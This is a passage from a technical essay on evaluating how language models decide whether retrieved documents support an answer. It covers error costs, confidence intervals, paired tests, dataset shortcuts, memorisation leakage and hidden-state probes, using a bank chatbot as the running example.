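An error rate counts both mistakes equally, but a false refusal may cost the bank a phone call, while a false acceptance may lead a customer to plan around a loan that doesn't exist. If a false acceptance costs C_A and a false refusal costs C_R, then

expected cost per question = u × f × C_A + (1 − u) × r × C_R

For models A and B, whose rates mirror each other, the costs are equal when

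C_A ÷ C_R = (1 − u) ÷ u

With 10% unanswerable questions, the break-even ratio is 9. If a false acceptance is penalized five times as heavily as a false refusal, A still has the lower total penalty, despite its 40% false acceptance rate. If it is penalized 20 times as heavily, the total penalty over 100 questions is 84.5 for A and 46 for B, where each false refusal adds 1. With 60% unanswerable questions, the break-even ratio is about 0.67, so B has the lower total penalty even when the two errors are penalized equally.

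The bank will rarely know these costs exactly, but it may only need to decide whether a false acceptance is more or less than nine times as bad. Using a single value for C_A is also a simplification, because some false acceptances happen to be correct. If the bank cares only about wrong figures, it should count those separately.

### Small classes and shared questions

Tests often contain few items of the kind that matters most. If a model gets 18 of 52 refusals right, its accuracy is 0.35, with a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.48 by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. With 180 of 520, the interval would be about 0.31 to 0.39. Ten times as many items make the interval only about three times narrower because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

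The precision of each rate depends on how many questions it is calculated from, not on the size of the whole test. *From Evidence to Judgment* treats differences below 0.034 as noise on its full set of 736 questions, but uses separate intervals for the 128 that call for a refusal. With 128 questions, a rate near 0.5 is uncertain by almost 0.09 in either direction.

A bootstrap interval understates uncertainty when the sample contains no errors. In Mohammadi's pilot, Claude made no unsupported claims once it had the instruction, and the pilot gives the interval as 0% to 0%. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws new samples from the observed cases, so if no case contains an error, no new sample can contain one. Only 25 of the 30 cases have an uncovered part, and zero errors in 25 independent cases would still be compatible with a real error rate of 10% of cases.

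The number of replies can also overstate the amount of evidence. Five replies to the same case are likely to share the same mistake, so Mohammadi's bootstrap resamples them as a group. The 808 samples in K-FinHallu come from 202 original dialogues, so treating them as independent will probably make the confidence intervals too narrow.

Comparing two models requires one more step if both answered the same questions. Suppose model X gets 18 of 52 right and model Y gets 28. Their separate intervals, 0.23 to 0.48 and 0.41 to 0.67, overlap, so the difference may look like chance. Whether it is depends on which questions each model got right:

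| | Both right | Only X right | Only Y right | Both wrong | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 18 | 0 | 10 | 24 | 0.2% |
| Second possibility | 6 | 12 | 22 | 12 | 12% |

A paired comparison uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't help show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favour X as Y. Ten out of ten in Y's favour would then be very unusual, but 22 out of 34 would not. The totals are the same in both rows, so nobody can run this test from published accuracies alone. Researchers have to release the result for each question.

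When Haiku graded the pilot's Claude and Llama replies, the separate intervals for the share of parts handled correctly were 42–66% and 34–54%, which overlap widely. The paired interval for the difference, calculated over the same 30 cases, just excluded zero. However, it covered only the uncertainty from the choice of cases, and the lead disappeared when Sonnet graded the replies. A narrow lead in a paired comparison is therefore weak evidence until it also appears with a second grader.

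## Checking for shortcuts and memorised answers

A judge could in principle score 0.887 on K-FinHallu's four-way test without reading any of the passages. GPT-5, the best untrained model, scored 0.855. The calculation assumes a judge that sees only the response and can tell from its style whether a language model has edited it. The judge then follows three rules:

- It labels every unedited answer "Faithful Answer", which is right for the 352 faithful answers and wrong for the 39 false acceptances.
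- It labels every edited answer "Hallucination", which is right for all 313.
- It labels every refusal "True Refusal", which is right for 52 and wrong for the other 52.

accuracy = (352 + 313 + 52) / 808 = 0.887

This figure is an upper bound based on reconstructed class sizes, not a finding about any model. No real judge would recognise every edit, since many change only a word or two. If d is the share of edited answers that the judge flags and f is the share of unedited answers that it flags by mistake, then

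accuracy = 0.5 + 0.387 × (d − f)

To match GPT-5, the judge would need a difference of about 0.92 between d and f. If it flagged 60% of the edited answers and 20% of the unedited ones, it would score only 0.655. Style alone is therefore unlikely to explain a score like GPT-5's, but the overall score isn't enough to rule it out.

Results for the separate classes can show whether a judge used the passages. GPT-5 rejected 36 of the 39 false acceptances in the six-way test, and their wording is unedited, so it must have used the passages. It is less clear that the Qwen3-8B that Cho and colleagues trained on labels alone did so. It got 45 of the 104 refusals right, fewer than a judge that gives them all the same label, and its four-way score does not show how it handled false acceptances. It may have learned mainly to recognise edited text. The version trained with a rationale got 78 of the refusals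 right, which it could not have done from the fixed refusal string alone.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that text from language models may contain traces of the model that wrote it, but they report no response-only baseline. They also don't break down the trained models' results by editor, which would be a useful check because GPT-4o made all the edits in the training data and Gemini made about half of those in the test data.

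### Withholding part of the input

Datasets for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis), have had the same problem. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone labelled far more of them correctly than one that always chose the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns in them. For example, one premise is about a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the hypothesis it leaves open adds that she wants to help provide for her family. An editor who adds "with branch approval" to the bank's answer could leave a similar clue.

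*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied this check to ten datasets and recommended that dataset makers report it routinely. Text written by language models contains such patterns too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones. Different models may therefore share stylistic patterns. If they do, K-FinHallu's use of two editors reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

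A designer can run four checks of this kind on a set of pairings:

| Check | What the judge receives | Expected result if there is no shortcut | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | The response | It can't tell edited answers from unedited ones | The edits leave recognisable traces |
| Context only | The passages | It can't tell answerable contexts from unanswerable ones | Rewriting or replacing passages leaves traces |
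| Question only | The question | It can't predict whether the context is answerable | Unanswerable questions sound different |
| Shuffled contexts | The question and response, with another question's passages | It rejects the answers and approves the refusals | The judge ignores the passages |

The fifth check is to report each contrast separately. A judge that sees only the response could still score 1 on the response contrast, so this score means little without the response-only baseline beside it.

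For the first three checks, the designer should train a simple classifier as well as trying an untrained model, since the classifier shows what a judge could learn from the training data. All versions of a dialogue have to be in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier might recognise a response it has already seen. The shuffled contexts are an easy test because their passages are about something else. A judge that fails it is clearly not using the context, but one that passes may still mistake a hard negative for evidence.

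A language model can pick up patterns that a word counter misses, so the data may contain shortcuts even when the baseline is near chance. A high baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but a particular judge may not be using it. *PARALLAX* (2026) proposes a cautious rule for hallucination detectors that read a model's internal states: if a text-only baseline does about as well as the detector, attribute the detector's score to the dataset's construction. A detector that leads the baseline by 0.05 in AUROC is still too close to escape this conclusion. The same rule would work equally well for judges.

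### Shortcuts learned in training

Zhang and colleagues showed that a shortcut can badly distort a model's behaviour. They trained four small models by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a higher reward more likely. When the context didn't contain the answer, a refusal earned +1 and any answer −1. When it did, a correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1.

In one version of the training data, all the answerable examples were single-passage questions from SQuAD and all the unanswerable ones were multi-passage questions. A model could decide when to refuse just by recognising the question type. In another version, each question came with both an answerable and an unanswerable context, so a model could no longer use this shortcut. The table shows two error rates for each model before and after training.

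| Model | Refused answerable multi-passage questions: before → mismatched / paired training | Answered unanswerable single-passage questions: before → mismatched / paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% → 95.6% / 10.6% | 45.4% → 83.2% / 13.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.9% → 37.0% / 12.5% | 13.0% → 60.1% / 20.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.9% → 46.7% / 17.8% | 49.5% → 57.4% / 20.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.8% → 9.6% / 16.0% | 20.3% → 26.4% / 9.7% |

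After the mismatched training, Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all multi-passage questions and answered most single-passage ones, whether or not the evidence was there. It would have looked excellent on a test with the same mismatch, because it refused only 1% of the answerable single-passage questions and answered only 3% of the unanswerable multi-passage ones. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the two sources, the model answered 63% of the unanswerable multi-passage questions and refused 62% of the answerable single-passage ones.

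The shortcut also affected questions from ConFiQA, which was not in the training data. After training with answerable SQuAD questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of ConFiQA's unanswerable questions, the same share as for SQuAD. The model had probably learned to recognise the format, a single short passage, rather than SQuAD itself.

Qwen3-4B was much less affected, so not every model trained on data with a shortcut relies on it. But all four models had higher decision accuracy on both kinds of question after paired training than after mismatched training. For Llama-3.1-8B, decision accuracy on multi-passage questions was 37.7% before training, 2.7% after mismatched training and 71.5% after paired training.

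The share of answerable examples matters too. These are averages for Llama-3.1-8B over the four parts of PFaithBench:

| Answerable share of training data | False acceptance rate | False refusal rate | Strict accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% | 3.4% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
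| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 24.3% |

A model can thus learn a general preference for answering or refusing from the mix alone. The best mix was close to even for the other two models as well, but the reward also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues penalised a wrong answer as heavily as a false refusal, training with 25% answerable examples almost failed for the two Llama models, though not for Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy on the true ConFiQA contexts was 1.4%, compared with 67.0% under the original reward. Designers should therefore check both error rates even when half the examples are answerable.

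### Correct answers without evidence

Leakage, in which a model gives the reference answer without the evidence, can come from partial evidence or guessing as well as from memorised knowledge. When Llama-3.1-8B had learned to answer everything, it was right on 53% of the unanswerable multi-passage questions and 13% of the single-passage ones. The multi-passage contexts still contain part of the evidence, and some of the questions ask for a comparison, which is easier to guess.

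An example from PFaithBench shows how a model can combine memory with the passage. The question is what the singer Camila Cabello's native language is. The counterfactual passage says that she was born in Havana and that her native language is Catalan. Llama-3.3-70B noted that this seemed inconsistent but correctly answered "Catalan". After the researchers removed the sentence about her language, it answered "Spanish", combining her birthplace from the passage with a fact from memory, that Spanish is the official language of Cuba.

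The leakage measure does not count this answer because the reference answer for the counterfactual context is "Catalan". Leakage is therefore close to zero on this part of the benchmark even when a model relies heavily on memory, and including these contexts in the average makes that reliance look rarer than it is. Comparing unsupported answers with both the reference answer and the real-world answer would correct this.

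Leakage also depends on how often a model answers unanswerable questions. The Olmo models had the lowest average leakage (5.8%) and the Llama models the highest (14.7%), but the Olmo models also answered fewer of these questions (14.6% against 36.4%). About 40% of the unsupported answers were correct in both families, compared with about 15% for the Qwen3.5 models with extended reasoning.

Within most model families, leakage rises with model size. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models rely more on internal knowledge when the context is insufficient. But larger models also know more, so leakage could rise even if they answered unsupported questions no more often. Llama-3.1-70B even had a lower false acceptance rate than Llama-3.1-8B (29.2% against 48.7%). Under either explanation, if more of a model's unsupported answers are correct, bank staff see fewer mistakes that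 could alert them that the model is answering without support.

### Reducing the influence of memory

The easiest check is to ask each question without any passages and note which ones the model gets right. This leaves the documents as realistic as before, but the designer has to repeat the check for every model. It can also miss facts that a model recalls only after a passage mentions a related name. Dropping the questions a model answers from memory makes the test less representative, because it removes the best-known facts.

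Another approach is to ask about obscure facts. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRGB Benchmark* that this stops working as newer models train on more of the internet. Questions about very recent events have the same problem once a later model has been trained on news about them.

Invented companies and people, as in LIT-RAGBench, stay unknown to models for longer, at least until the test itself ends up in training data. The bank could replace its own and its products' names with made-up ones. The model then couldn't recall the loan's term, though it might still guess a typical one. Replacing names consistently across many documents is laborious, and a made-up bank may lack the reputation and history that influence answers about a real one.

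Tan and colleagues instead take a fact about a real subject, replace its value with a placeholder and have a language model write a document around it. They then fill the placeholder with several values of the same type and ask the question again for each. The product sheet might give a maximum of seven years in one version, nine in the next and twelve in the third. A model that always answers "seven" gets only one of the three right. The benchmark averages the scores over the versions, so a model still gets credit for an occasional lucky answer. Requiring a correct answer to all three would be stricter.

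The method needs careful checking. When Tan and colleagues gave several leading models the relevant documents and no distracting ones, the models failed on about 30% of the samples. People then reviewed and corrected these samples. Among other things, they looked for values that contradicted the rest of the document, such as a twelve-year loan in a sheet that describes every loan as short-term.

Counterfactual passages contradict facts the model learned in training. This makes it easy to tell whether an answer came from the passage or from training, but it also tests whether the model will accept a claim that looks false. A model that answers "seven years" when the passage says "seventy" may have read the passage correctly but treated the figure as a misprint.

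These remedies all help to measure how well a model reads, but a bank also needs to know how often its chatbot will answer from memory, which a test without familiar facts can't measure. It is therefore worth testing both real and altered facts, in contexts that are otherwise as similar as possible. The difference between the two false acceptance rates roughly shows how much familiarity contributes.

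Models can also memorise the test items. Muhamed and colleagues recommend generating new items for each evaluation, and they support this with a bound on how likely a fixed test is to mislead. Let n be the number of items, ε the largest acceptable error in the score, and Δ the largest gap that has opened between a model's expected score on the original kind of item and on current ones. If Δ is smaller than ε, then the probability of exceeding that error is at most

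2 × exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

With 1,600 items and an acceptable error of five percentage points, the limit is 0.07% when there is no gap. It rises to 11% with a gap of two points and exceeds 100% with a gap of four, so it then guarantees nothing. The formula assumes independent items, but RefusalBench's 1,600 single-document items come from only 100 questions, so the guarantee is weaker than the formula gives. New items also don't remove stylistic shortcuts if the same models write them in the same way.

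### Reading the evidence state from inside a model

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, combined several of these precautions and then examined what goes on inside the model before it answers. They took 797 questions from each of three datasets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and replaced the names in the documents consistently to make memorised answers useless. Each of the 2,391 questions came with three sets of five documents:

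- **Answer:** the gold document and four similar documents.
- **Refuse:** five similar documents without the gold one.
- **Conflict:** the gold document, a copy with a different answer, and three similar documents.

Every question appears once with each label, so the label can't be predicted from the question alone. A classifier based on word frequencies in the question and documents scored 0.356, and a ready-made natural language inference model scored 0.369, compared with 0.333 for chance.

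Huq and colleagues also ran 16 language models without documents, and accuracy ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. They take this to confirm that the models could not recall the substituted answers. The evidence is weaker than it looks because these appear to be accuracies over the three labels, and a model that always attempts an answer would score 0.333 whether it remembered or invented its answers. Counting how often the models gave the substituted answer would be a more direct check.

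The researchers then gave each model the documents and question. At the last token of the prompt, before the model started its reply, they recorded its hidden states, which are the numbers it computes at each layer. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, to predict the label from the hidden states of a single layer. They used 70% of the questions for training, 10% for choosing the layer and 20% for testing. For comparison, they tried four prompts that told the models how to respond when the evidence was missing or conflicting.

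| Model | Trained to follow instructions | Best of the four prompts | Classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | No | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Yes | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Yes | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Yes | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The classifier reached up to 0.91, while prompted behaviour was near chance for many models. The gap is largest for models that had never learned to follow instructions, so it is unsurprising that they disobeyed a rule about refusing. gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model, matched the classifier with its best prompt. The scoring may also have hurt the prompted models, because a program looked for set refusal and conflict phrases, and most models had only 64 tokens for their reply.

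Even so, the results suggest that a model can accept a defective context even when its hidden states contain signs of the problem. Llama-3.2-3B answered every question, including all those with missing or conflicting evidence. Yet the classifier, using the model's hidden states from before it began to answer, mistook only 9% of these defective contexts for answerable ones. In the other cases, signs of the problem were present but may not have affected the answer.

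The same applies to false refusals. With the four prompts, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct handled an average of 41% of the answerable contexts correctly, while the classifier identified 86% of them as answerable. This is consistent with K-FinHallu, where Gemini-2.5-Flash rejected most of the unsupported answers it was shown but wrote many of its own. In such cases, changing how the model decides whether to answer may help more than improving how it reads the context.

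### What a readable signal does not prove

The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples that the language model did not have. The classifier's success shows that hidden states contain information that distinguishes the three kinds of context, but not that the language model uses this information when it writes.

Earlier studies also found such signals. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) trained a linear classifier on the last hidden layer and compared it with one trained on the initial word embeddings, which should not encode answerability. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looked for a single direction in a model's activations that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), an observer model read text written by another model, and the observer's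 activations revealed which parts lacked support. This shows only that a language model's activations carry this information when it reads such text, and is not evidence of what the writing model had represented.

Huq and colleagues tested whether the signal affects behaviour by copying a hidden state from one example into another with a different label. The classifier's later predictions often shifted to the source example's label. This test is partly circular because the outcome is still a classifier's prediction from the altered states. The written replies changed considerably in 63–83% of cases, but the copied state contains information about the source question as well as its evidence. The researchers conclude that the signal can influence the text but does not fully explain it.

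In another experiment, they added the average difference between two kinds of context to the model's activations. This changed how often some models refused or reported a conflict, which is better evidence that such a direction affects the reply. However, classifiers usually read the signal best from hidden states, while changing the output of the feed-forward blocks had the strongest effect. The information that a classifier reads most easily may therefore not be what drives the reply.

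The classifier could also be relying on cues that the surface baselines missed. Every Conflict set contains two nearly identical documents, so a program might recognise these sets by detecting the duplication rather than the disagreement. Each Answer set contains a document that belongs to the question, which may match the question more closely than anything in the Refuse sets. Word frequencies over the combined text capture neither cue well. When 60 examples were translated into another language and back, the classifier's accuracy remained at 0.80 or above for the two models tested, but the paired documents in the Conflict sets would still have resembled each other. A baseline that uses only search scores and the similarity between documents would be a better check.

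Some contexts may also be wrongly labelled answerable. HotpotQA questions usually need facts from at least two documents, but Huq and colleagues kept only the document associated with the answer.

The classifiers' accuracy also dropped when the question came before the documents. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when a classifier trained on contexts of five documents was tested on contexts of twenty.

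On RAGTruth, whose errors come from models' own answers, the classifiers for four models reached accuracies of 0.84–0.92 without further training. But macro-F1, which weights the common and rare classes equally, was only 0.63–0.65. For the models with about 0.91 accuracy, this implies an F1 of roughly 0.3 on the rarer class. To screen answers this way, a bank would need labelled examples from its own documents and access to the model's activations.
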